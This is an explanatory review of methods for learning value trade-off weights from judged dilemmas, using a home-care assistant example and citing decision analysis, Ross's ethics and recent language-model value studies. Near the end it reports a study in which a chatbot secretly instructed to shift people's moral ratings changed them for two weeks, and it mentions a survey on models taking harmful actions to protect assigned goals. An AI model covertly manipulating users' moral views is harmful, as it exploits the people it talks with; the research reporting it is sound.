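# Learning Value Trade-offs from Dilemmas: Consistency, Underdetermination and Justification

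## What a value structure is and why dilemmas are used to find it

A value structure consists of the things that matter to someone in a choice and how much each counts when they conflict. Most people can easily name what matters to them. Asked what a good carer should protect, they will mention the client's safety, freedom to decide and perhaps privacy. Very few could say how much privacy they would give up for how much safety, although they make that trade-off every time they decide a case. Decision analysts, moral philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have therefore tried to infer these trade-offs from the decisions people make when values conflict.

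### Scores, differences and weights

For example, safety, autonomy and privacy are the three things that matter in what a software assistant does in a home-care service for elderly clients. Each is a value dimension, meaning something that matters in a choice and on which every option can be scored. Here the scores run from -2 (very bad for that value) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (very good).

A client has had a bad fall and mildly objects to a call for help. Calling a nurse might score +1 on safety, -1 on autonomy and 0 on privacy. Leaving the client alone might score -1 on safety and 0 on the other two. An experienced care worker says the assistant should call, and this answer is a judgement. Subtracting the rejected option's scores from the chosen option's gives the difference vector (2, -1, 0), which means that calling gains two units of safety and loses one unit of autonomy. The case is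 a dilemma because each option does better than the other on at least one dimension, so the vector has both a positive and a negative entry.

A weight is a number that expresses how much one unit on a dimension counts. S, A and P are the weights on safety, autonomy and privacy. The additive model multiplies each of an option's scores by the weight for that dimension, adds the results, and picks the option with the larger sum. With S = 3, A = 2 and P = 2, the weighted sum is 3 - 2 = 1 for calling the nurse and -3 for leaving the client alone, so the model picks the call. The difference vector gives the same answer, because its weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × (-1) = 4, which is above zero. The additive model reproduces a judgement exactly when the weighted sum of its difference vector is positive. Only the proportions between the weights matter, since doubling all three changes no choice, and analysts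 usually scale them to add up to 1 (here 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7).

Suppose the care worker judges four dilemmas in all.

| Judgement | What the care worker chose | Difference (safety, autonomy, privacy) | What the additive model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Call a nurse after a bad fall, despite a mild objection | (2, -1, 0) | 2S > A |
| J2 | Allow a walk the client badly wants, at a small risk | (-1, 2, 0) | 2A > S |
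| J3 | Tell the doctor of a symptom the client would rather keep private | (1, 0, -1) | S > P |
| J4 | Refuse to send the family full camera footage, forgoing a slight gain in safety | (-1, 0, 2) | 2P > S |

The weights 3, 2 and 2 satisfy all four conditions. Equal weights do not quite manage it, because they leave J3 as a tie.

A value model is a rule that takes the scores of the options and returns the better option. The additive model is the standard kind, but others use priorities or rules.

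### Why only conflicts reveal the weights

Now suppose the service considers fitting a handrail that would make the client both safer and freer to move about, with no effect on privacy. The difference vector is (1, 1, 0), so the additive model favours the handrail whenever S + A is above zero, which is true for any positive weights. Someone who cares ten times as much about safety as about autonomy will approve, and so will someone with the opposite priorities. Observing more approvals of this kind would not help to tell the two people apart.

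Decision analysts call the option without the handrail dominated because it is worse on some dimension and better on none. Keeney (1975) pointed out in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that once a decision maker has eliminated the dominated options, getting more of one objective means accepting less of another. The weights affect the decision only among the options that remain, so only choices among those options give information about the weights.

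Judgements about conflicts, such as J1, narrow the range of possible weights. By choosing the nurse, the care worker rules out every set of weights on which one unit of autonomy is worth two or more units of safety. J2 rules out the opposite extreme, on which one unit of safety is worth two or more of autonomy. Together, the two judgements place the weight of autonomy somewhere between half and twice that of safety. This range is provisional, since people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day. Asking for the exact exchange rate would yield more information. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) do this in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of their textbook on decisions with several objectives, where they ask how much of one objective the decision maker would give up for a fixed improvement in another. But that question is hard to answer about a client's dignity, whereas care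 workers already have to decide which of two options would be right.

One problem with asking people how important each value is to them is that importance in the abstract has no unit. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, warns against this. People give safety a very high weight because of its name, even though the options being compared may hardly differ in safety. A weight has meaning only relative to a scale. Suppose the step from -2 to +2 on a safety scale covered the difference between death and full health. If the scale were redefined so that the same step covered the difference between a bruise and no bruise, the weight on safety would have to shrink.

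There is also evidence, from language models rather than people, that abstract answers about values can differ from decisions in conflicts. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a standard 40-item value questionnaire and then asked them 1,440 questions, each built around a conflict between two of ten basic human values. Another language model scored how strongly the answers to the conflict questions expressed each value. Compared with the questionnaire, scores for tradition and benevolence were higher in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points on a six-point scale. Scores for conformity were lower in nine models, by 0.99 points on average, and scores for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) were lower in eight.

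The design may explain some of this, because benevolence was paired only with power and achievement, two values that are easy to rank below it. But universalism was paired with the same two values and fell, so the pairing cannot be the whole explanation. A later result in the same experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that a dilemma exposes a fixed set of priorities. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to speak for one side of a conflict or the other, its scores moved in the expected direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Conflicts are necessary for finding weights, but those weights depend on how the question is put as well as on who answers it.

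### What the weighted sum assumes

The additive model owes much of its popularity to being easy to compute and explain. It also rests on a substantive assumption about the person whose judgements it represents. In the general form given by Smith and Dyer (2021) in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, each dimension has its own function, which turns the level an option reaches into a value between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The overall value is the weighted sum of these values, with weights that add up to 1. With three or more dimensions, a function of this form exists if and only if the dimensions are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that preferences over any group of dimensions do not depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed.

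In the home-care example, a single set of weights requires that the rate at which the care worker trades safety against autonomy not depend on how much privacy the client has. This requirement may fail, because a client who already lives with a camera in every room may have a stronger claim to be left alone in other respects. A unit of autonomy would then count for more when privacy is at -2 than when it is at +2. The Government Analysis Function describes a practical sign of this problem, which is that someone declines to state a preference between two criteria because "it depends" on a third. It advises redrawing the criteria when this happens, which is usually simpler than adopting a more complicated formula.

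Treating the scores from -2 to +2 as equally spaced assumes that a move from -2 to -1 on safety counts exactly as much as a move from +1 to +2. Smith and Dyer show that this assumption can fail even where preferential independence holds. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so an additive model exists. But if an analyst asks this person for the halfway point in quality between 0.2 and 1.0, the natural answer is 0.6, while the correct additive model puts it at about 0.45. A weighted sum built on such answers, even if they are sincere, can rank options wrongly.

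### Ross's duties and the analysts' weights

The idea that several considerations bear on a choice, and that none always outweighs the others, predates decision analysis. Its best-known modern statement is by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) introduced the term "prima facie duty" for a feature of an act, such as keeping a promise, that would make the act a duty if nothing else of moral significance were involved. He listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence and self-improvement, and a duty not to injure others, but did not claim the list was complete. These duties often conflict. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, has a prima facie duty to do each. Ross thought that preventing the accident plainly comes first here, but that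 the promise still counts for something even when one breaks it.

Ross argued against both Kant, who held that duties such as keeping promises admit no exceptions, and G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who held that the only duty is to produce the most good. He answered Moore and Rashdall with a numerical example. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, Ross thought it not at all self-evident that one should break it. He thought only a much greater disparity would justify that. An additive model can easily accommodate this by making promise-keeping a separate dimension with a weight equal to, say, 50 units of good.

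Ross's view is harder to capture by ranking the duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he thought some duties were usually weightier than others. The duty not to harm generally came ahead of the duty to do good, but a large enough benefit could reverse the order. Similarly, no strict ranking of the three values reproduces all four of the care worker's judgements, though the weights 3, 2 and 2 do. Always putting safety first contradicts J2, always putting autonomy first contradicts J1, and always putting privacy first contradicts J3.

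Yet Ross would not have accepted the weights either. He held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but that no principle leads from the separate duties to the verdict, which he compared to a judgement about the beauty of a poem. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, write that Ross denies that there is an algorithm. Instead, one studies the situation until one forms what Ross called "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is the more pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls later complained that a theory which lists principles without saying how to weigh them is only half a conception.

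Learning weights from judged dilemmas takes from Ross the idea that moral convictions are the data of ethics, and that some must be rejected when they conflict with others that hold up better under reflection. Unlike Ross, it also assumes that a value's weight carries over from one case to the next. Past judgements will not yield weights that work for new cases if a promise has a different weight in every situation, or if certain values cannot be weighed against each other at all, as some philosophers hold.

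Decision analysts made that assumption for practical reasons, and it has often worked well enough. Keeney describes working with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Doctors ran short if the nurse ordered too little, and blood passed its legal limit of twenty-one days and was wasted if the nurse ordered too much. Keeney checked that the nurse's preferences met the required independence conditions and built a function that appeared to represent them reasonably well. The field that grew out of such work is called multi-attribute value theory, or multi-attribute utility theory when outcomes are uncertain.

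### Conflicting goals in artificial agents

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and the familiar worry was that a machine would pursue a single goal without limit. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, the psychologist Muraven (2017) proposed giving an artificial agent many conflicting goals. Muraven argued that people rarely pursue one goal without limit because they hold several basic goals at once, and the longer they suppress one in favour of another, the weaker the suppression becomes. An agent built the same way would settle into an unstable balance in which no one goal takes over. A mistake in describing one goal would also do less damage, since the other goals would still counteract it.

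Such an agent needs a way to decide which goal prevails, but the proposal gives little detail on this. Muraven's *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) lists influences on which goal a person pursues at a given moment: how much the person values the outcome and expects to reach it, habit, cues in the surroundings, how near the outcome seems, whether it looks like a loss or a gain, and whether one act would serve several goals. The paper calls for fuller models of goal conflict and suggests testing simplified agents on known dilemmas such as the trolley problem, but it gives no procedure for learning how much of one goal to give up for another.

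Others have since tried to extract trade-offs from choices, mostly those of language models. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) surveys this work, including that of Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who fitted a utility model to forced choices between pairs of outcomes. The survey concludes that the models express structured priorities, but that these depend on how they are elicited. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) comes closest to the arithmetic of difference vectors. It represents a conflict between two values as a difference between quantities read from a language model's internal activations, and uses these quantities to predict conflicts between pairs of values that were not in the original data. The method worked across five models, but it did better on conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy and failed for values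 with few links to the rest.

### Predicting a judgement and having a reason

Muraven's list mixes reasons to pursue an outcome, such as its value, with factors that may explain why a person pursues it but are hardly reasons to do so, such as having pursued it yesterday or seeing a poster that brought it to mind. A model that included habit and cues might well predict behaviour better than one that left them out, but be a worse guide to action.

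So there are two questions to ask of any value model. The first is whether it predicts people's judgments. Keeney reports an early test with twenty US Air Force pilots. For each pilot, Yntema and Klem built a function expressing how safe a landing would be, given the cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then had the pilots choose one situation from each of forty pairs, compared these choices with those the functions implied, and found the match satisfactory.

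The other question is whether the model's result gives anyone a reason to act. The Government Analysis Function calls its method normative rather than descriptive, but only in the limited sense that the result indicates which decision would be consistent with the preferences the decision maker has already stated. That is a reason to act only if the decision maker has grounds to stand by those preferences. Suppose the care workers in the example habitually overruled clients with dementia whenever it saved time. A model fitted to their judgements could perfectly predict the next time they would overrule a client, but the prediction would not justify that decision to the client.

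## Choosing the values and writing the dilemmas

The home-care example started with three value dimensions, a complete set of scores and four cases that happened to separate the weights fairly well. Anyone building a real value model has to produce these first. Mistakes here are hard to spot later because they usually show up as odd weights or as people who seem to contradict themselves.

### Where a list of values comes from

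One source of values is psychological theory. Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values on a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. The refined version, which Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) describe in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, has nineteen values in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Moral Foundations Theory has a shorter list, with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Such lists make it easy to compare results across studies. But their designers wanted to describe people in general, and privacy is not a separate value among Schwartz's nineteen.

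Experts can tie a general theory to particular cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) took 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection where experts listed what good reasoning about each dilemma should consider. In 113 of them, an expert described the conflict as "between X and Y", such as between obligations to housemates and the obligation to be at work on time. The study used descriptions like these to identify the conflict and looked for pairs of values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so that each value clearly favoured one option.

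A list of values can also come from the dilemmas themselves. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 everyday actions, such as eating a food one dislikes, and it turned each into a situation with a conflict and a yes-or-no decision (in this example, a friend has put a lot of effort into the dish). GPT-4 then wrote a short story about the bad consequences of each choice and listed the people affected and the values at stake for them. From more than 50,000 such dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100 dilemmas. They then drew 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a final set of 1,360.

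Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, started from reasons people had given. Their 1,618 dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and others reply with a verdict and an explanation. A language model extracted 3,783 different value expressions from these explanations and from others that language models had written for comparison. Many were too specific to be useful, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". Automatic clustering produced 73 groups with low coherence. GPT-4o-mini then relabelled and rearranged the groups, and five people reviewed the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

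The 60-value list is the better starting point for a model of people's trade-offs because it is based largely on the reasons behind real verdicts. The 301 values partly reflect what GPT-4 tends to generate. For example, more than half of those that correspond to one of Aristotle's virtues concern truthfulness. Chiu and colleagues did check their dilemmas against posts from the same Reddit forum. For five posts that closely matched a generated dilemma, about 60% of the values GPT-4 had listed also appeared in the comments. This result is reassuring, but the test was small.

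### Too few dimensions, too many, or the same one twice

Leaving out a dimension makes sound judgements look like mistakes. Without privacy, the care worker's refusal to send the family the camera footage (J4) has the difference vector (-1, 0), a loss of safety with nothing gained, and no positive weights can reproduce it. J3 becomes a gain in safety with no loss, so it no longer gives information about the weights. A clash like the one in J4 is a useful sign that a dimension is missing. GenEth, a program that derives principles from decided cases, responds to clashes by adding a feature.

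Too many dimensions cause the opposite problem, because the model can then fit any set of answers. If every option in every dilemma had one value in its favour that appeared nowhere else in the data, the model could match whatever people answered by putting a large weight on the value unique to each chosen option. It would be useless for predicting answers to a new dilemma. DailyDilemmas is closer to this case than its size suggests. A value that barely passed the cut, with 100 appearances in 50,000 dilemmas, should appear in about three of the final 1,360.

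More dimensions also require more questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, show that the number of comparisons needed to find the weights to a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. This is the easy case, where the answers do come from a weighted sum. If we can assume only that more of each good thing is never worse, even finding the best outcome takes, in the worst case, a number of questions that grows exponentially.

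Overlap between values is harder to notice. Russo and colleagues' 60 values include both autonomy and freedom, and both care and compassion. If two values nearly always receive the same scores, the judgements determine only their combined weight, and the fit divides that weight between them almost arbitrarily. An analyst who looks at each weight separately may conclude that neither value matters much, even if their combined weight is the largest.

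One way to choose the level of detail is to build several levels and compare them. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name the core value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. This produced 2,288 values, which they merged in stages into 175, then 33, then four. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels, and both accepted 92% of them. The final four values, which include "Security & Stability", are broad enough for comparing whole forums. A home-care service would need more detail, but only for the few values its own cases involve.

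### How a wrong score becomes a wrong weight

Once the values are chosen, someone has to score each option on each of them. Many datasets, including DailyDilemmas, record which values support each option but not how strongly. Chen and colleagues allow each option only one value. In the home-care example, leaving out the strengths would turn J1 from (2, -1, 0) into (1, -1, 0), and J2 from (-1, 2, 0) into (-1, 1, 0). J1 would then require S > A and J2 would require A > S. The care worker would look inconsistent, but only because the coding had discarded how bad the fall was and how much the client wanted the walk.

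A single wrong score can distort the fitted weights without making the judgements inconsistent. Suppose the scorer of J2 did not realise how much the walk meant to the client, and gave it a gain of one unit of autonomy instead of the correct two. J2 would then require A > S, and all four judgements would still be consistent, for example with weights of 3, 4 and 2. But if the care worker's real weights are 3, 2 and 2, the fitted model gives more weight to autonomy than to safety when the care worker does the reverse, and nobody could discover this from the judgements alone.

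Systematic errors do less harm to predictions. If the scorer halves every autonomy score, the fit doubles the weight on autonomy, and the predictions stay the same as long as that person also scores the new cases. If someone else does, the predictions go wrong. It therefore helps to have two people score a sample of options independently. It also helps to settle all the scores before anyone sees the judgements, so that nobody inflates a score to fit a verdict.

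People judge the story they read and never see the scores, so the text has to match the scores. Rahman and colleagues needed three dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, covered different areas of life, and made similar demands on the reader. They started from a corpus of real requests for advice, used a language model to shortlist 30, and narrowed these to three over three rounds of discussion.

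Language models used as judges may also have seen the dilemma before. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each Reddit post in neutral terms, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum in three attempts. They gave the originals to one group of people and the retellings to another, and asked both what had happened. The two groups' answers agreed 86% to 92% of the time.

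### Which cases to ask about

Suppose the home-care service collects judgements only about cameras. More filming always makes the client safer and always reduces autonomy and privacy by equal amounts. The care worker accepts a camera after a bad fall, with the difference vector (2, -1, -1), and rejects one that would add little, with the difference vector (-1, 1, 1). These judgements require 2S > A + P and A + P > S. With S fixed at 3, the other two weights must add up to between 3 and 6, but A = 4 and P = 0 fits as well as A = 0 and P = 4. More camera cases would not show how to divide the total between A and P, because the two always appear as a sum.

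A dilemma in which autonomy and privacy conflict can show which has more weight. Suppose a client wants the assistant to share their location with a friend, which respects their autonomy but reduces their privacy. If the care worker says the assistant should share it, the difference vector is (0, 1, -1), so the weight on autonomy (A) must exceed the weight on privacy (P). Before collecting any judgements, it is worth checking that every pair of dimensions has different values in at least one of the planned difference vectors.

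Random sampling from real life does not guarantee this, because each setting has its own typical conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that security often clashed with self-actualisation and growth in the career forum, but more often with respect, connection or commitment in the forums for men, women and friendships. A model fitted to career dilemmas would therefore have little data on the conflicts common in friendships. Balancing the sample by topic does not solve this either. Chiu and colleagues did so, and their values were still very unevenly distributed. It is better to balance the sample by which values conflict and by how much.

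Active learning chooses each question based on the answers so far. After J1 and J2, the weight on autonomy lies between half and twice the weight on safety. A dilemma with the difference vector (3, -1, 0) would add no information, since all weights in that range give the same answer. One with (1, -1, 0) would show whether autonomy counts for more or less than safety, and so rule out a large part of the range.

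Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that this efficiency depends on assumptions that moral judgements may violate. They simulated people whose judgements violated these assumptions in three ways, and compared two kinds of active learning with random questions. One asks about the pair closest to the model's current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the question likely to reduce uncertainty the most.

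- **Preferences that change partway through.** The simulated people simplified their preferences, made them more complex or replaced them altogether. With few features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly and beat random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions or did worse, because they had built on answers that no longer applied.
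- **The wrong kind of model.** When the person followed, say, a small decision tree and the learner assumed a weighted sum, active learning could at best find the closest weighted sum. If the mismatch was large, it had no real advantage over random questions.
- **Noisy answers.** The Bayesian method remained more efficient when people wavered mainly over close calls. If the preferences themselves fluctuated from one question to the next, it was better only when the fluctuations were small.

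Active learning thus makes sense for someone with steady views and a short list of dimensions. It is still wise to choose some cases at random, because questions picked to suit one kind of model may be poor evidence for another. A practical difficulty is that the most informative question is often one where the current model rates the options almost equally, and people may well find such questions the hardest to answer.

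### What people choose when they need not pick a side

Most studies force a choice between two options, which can hide a preference for something else. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise that kept something from both sides and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. They asked five people about each dilemma. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, and it made little difference whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. In an earlier experiment by Guzmán and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, 71% of 1,745 participants made a compromise judgement at least once when faced with dilemmas about war.

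In the additive model, a compromise that scores exactly halfway between two options on every dimension also has a weighted sum halfway between theirs, so the model can never rank it above both. Yet people often prefer compromises. Either good compromises keep more than half of what each side wanted, or people mind a second unit of loss more than the first. If the second explanation is right, the steps from -2 to +2 are not equally spaced. Compromises that come in degrees, such as how many minutes of footage to send the family, are especially informative because the point a person chooses comes close to showing the rate at which they trade one value for another.

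### Priorities that concern the whole rule

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) raise the more basic question of whether judgements about single cases can show how a person wants all cases decided. In their model, a person holds several priorities, and each priority ranks complete decision rules, which give an answer for every case that might arise. One priority might favour rules that save more lives, and another rules that protect the person's family. Priority j gives each rule F a utility u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to 1.

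The model then derives an answer to a single case, with options y and y′, in four steps:

1. Hold fixed what a rule does in every other case. Take the rule's utility when it picks y here, and subtract its utility when it picks y′. The result is how strongly priority j favours y against that background.
2. Combine these differences over all possible backgrounds, for example by averaging them, to get one number per priority.
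3. Multiply each number by the priority's weight. Add up the evidence for y, called s⁺, and separately the evidence for y′, called s⁻.
4. Compare the total, s⁺ + s⁻, and the margin, s⁺ - s⁻, with two thresholds. If the total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the margin is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the answer is clear.

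Suppose the care worker feels conflict whenever the margin is less than a quarter of the total. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, J1 has 6 units of evidence for calling the nurse and 2 against. The margin is half the total, so the answer is clear. J2, the walk, has 4 units in favour and 3 against, a margin of only a seventh of the total. The additive model treats both as plain judgements, although the care worker would struggle with J2.

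Standard random-utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry model, give each option a single score and treat a choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are exactly the special case of theirs in which every priority is separable and both thresholds are zero. A priority is separable if what it favours in one case, and how strongly, never depends on what happens in other cases. When both thresholds are zero, conflict can appear only as random variation between the two answers.

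Fairness often violates the first restriction. Suppose the service can make one late visit on Monday and one on Tuesday, and two clients, Ann and Ben, need it equally. A care worker who wants to share the visits fairly favours the rules "Ann then Ben" and "Ben then Ann" over the rules that send both visits to one client. Monday's visit should then go to Ann if Tuesday's goes to Ben, and to Ben if Tuesday's goes to Ann. These two cases carry equal weight and cancel out, so the priority on fairness doesn't help decide who gets Monday's visit.

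Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly inseparable, and prove that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal its weight. They show that missing this weight can have severe consequences. Suppose Ann is the care worker's cousin, and the care worker gives a weight of 0.9 to sharing fairly and 0.1 to family. A standard learner detects only the preference for family and sends Ann both visits. By the care worker's own priorities, that rule has a utility of 0.1, while sharing the visits has a utility of 0.95.

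Proportionality, the idea that each group should get a certain share, behaves the same way when the target shares in this example are equal. A slightly unequal target causes a different error. If Ann should get just over half of the visits, the answer to each separate question slightly favours Ann. A standard learner will fit these answers perfectly and learn a rule that gives Ann every visit.

Better analysis of the same data would not recover a perfectly inseparable priority, so the questions have to change. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, then interpreting their choices in light of those priorities. This could correct the error about unequal shares, but if the choices show no sign of a priority, researchers have to ask another kind of question to learn its weight.

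Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole policies for allocating donor hearts, described by measures such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. People could also answer that two results were equally good. The method needed about 40 comparisons per person. Judged by the combined weights, the current US policy achieved 66% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, while a policy designed to fit those weights achieved 95%. These figures show that such weights can guide policy design, but not whether the weights are right.

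### Letting people say they cannot decide

The other restriction, that conflict is just noise, also looks doubtful. Flanigan and Si analyzed interviews in which 20 people had each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, they found at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

They then simulated what happens when people like this have to choose anyway. Each decision had five candidates described by five features. Each of the 40 simulated people weighted the features differently, and a Bayesian active learner that assumed the standard model learned from their choices. When the simulated people could not decide, they followed one of three habits. The losses below measure how far the learned rule's choices fall short of the best available ones, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

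| How people settled choices they could not decide | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. For people who fell back on their most important priority, the weight on that priority was too high in 38 of 40 runs. This matters to anyone using the weights to describe what someone cares about.

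Letting people report indecision avoids this and can also speed up learning. In the home-care example, a forced answer to J2 shows only that autonomy counts for more than half as much as safety. If the care worker could instead say "I can't decide", and still felt conflict at margins below a quarter, that answer would put the weight on autonomy between 0.30 and 0.83 times the weight on safety.

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared learners over 100 questions. At a moderate level of indecision, a learner that used reports of indecision reduced the total error in the weights (at most 2) to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 by the end. A learner using forced choices ended with an error of 0.16, even though its simulated people answered exactly as the standard model assumes. A learner that discarded every question on which people were undecided did worst, with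 an error of 0.34. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "cannot decide" button may be enough.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might report indecision to avoid effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and the benefit might be smaller with a fixed list. When indecision was most widespread, forced choices that followed the standard model did better. Still, the option to report indecision is easy to add, and repeating some questions later would show whether people use it consistently.

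### Keeping other influences out

What people have just been doing can also shift their judgements. Rahman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Everyone read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then did the same with a second dilemma, but first 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each) for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the models not to recommend anything and named no values in the instructions. Finally, everyone handled a third dilemma without AI.

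After the conversations, people's priorities had moved towards personal values and away from social ones, compared with those who had only read the summary. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and was similar for all three models. Most of it came from self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared.

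The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Rahman and colleagues scored the priorities people reported but not which option their advice favoured, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed. Still, anyone who plans to have a chatbot interview people about their values should worry that the interview will alter the answers. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring priorities by some independent means before any such conversation, or again after a delay.

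A delay may not be enough if the chatbot was trying to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated an immoral act from 1 to 9, then had five minutes to discuss it with a chatbot secretly instructed to push low ratings up and high ratings down. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, these conversations shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral ones had no effect.

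## Fitting numerical weights to people's judgements

The conditions in the home-care example treat every judgement as exact, so a set of weights either reproduces it or fails. But people are sometimes inconsistent, especially when the options are close, and no weights can reproduce two contradictory answers. The standard method therefore uses weights to predict how likely each answer is, and selects the weights that make the answers people gave most likely.

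### The logistic choice model

The method has five steps.

1. Calculate the weighted sum of the difference vector, D, as in the additive model. D is positive if the weights favour the option the person chose.
2. Multiply D by a sharpness constant, k, which expresses how reliably the person follows their weights.
3. Use the logistic function to turn the result into the probability of the person's answer: 1 / (1 + e^(-kD)).
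4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the answers. The product is called the likelihood of the weights.
5. Pick the weights with the highest likelihood (maximum likelihood), or combine the likelihood with a prior, which says how plausible each set of weights was beforehand (Bayesian inference).

If either D or k is zero, the probability is one half. As k grows, the model approaches the strict additive one. With k = 5 and weights that add up to 1, the probability is 62% when D is 0.1 and 90% when D is 0.45.

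This comparison tests two sets of weights against the care worker's four judgements. The safety-leaning set is 0.40 for safety, 0.35 for autonomy and 0.25 for privacy. The autonomy-leaning set is 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, in the same order.

| Judgement | Safety-leaning: D | Probability | Autonomy-leaning: D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (nurse) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| J2 (walk) | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
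| J3 (symptom) | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| J4 (footage) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | | 0.31 | | 0.27 |

The four judgements barely separate the two sets of weights. If these were the only possible sets and were equally plausible beforehand, the safety-leaning set would now have a probability of 0.313 / (0.313 + 0.266), or about 54%. A new case that trades one unit of safety for one of autonomy would separate them better.

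The weights with the highest likelihood don't always reproduce the most judgements. At this sharpness, the weights 3, 2 and 2 have a likelihood of 0.29. Equal weights have a higher likelihood, 0.30, even though they leave J3 tied, because they make two of the other three answers much more probable. The best-fitting weights are about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28, with a likelihood of 0.32.

The best-fitting weights also depend on k. As k rises, the likelihood comes to depend almost entirely on the closest judgement, and the weights move towards 3, 2 and 2, which make the smallest D as large as possible. Autonomy's share falls from 0.35 to 0.29 even though the care worker's judgements are unchanged. These judgements cannot determine k, because they never contradict each other and maximum likelihood would therefore raise k without limit. An analyst has to fix k, put a prior on it, or repeat some questions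 to see how often the answers change.

### Borrowing information from other people

Most people will judge only a handful of dilemmas. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed, shows each visitor thirteen. In each one, the visitor decides whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

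Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these answers to estimate each person's weights. To reduce the number of weights, they translated the site's twenty characters, and details such as whether a pedestrian is crossing on a red light, into 18 abstract features. Saving a female doctor, for instance, counts towards both "female" and "doctor". In their model, the probability of swerving is the logistic function of the weighted difference between the two outcomes. There is no separate k, because the weights need not add up to 1 and their overall size has the same effect.

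Eighteen weights are still too many to learn from thirteen answers, so the model also assumes that the people in a group, such as a country, resemble one another. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average. The model learns that average, how much people vary around it, and which weights are correlated. If people who give a high weight to infants usually give a high weight to pregnant women too, one answer about an infant helps estimate both weights. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model.

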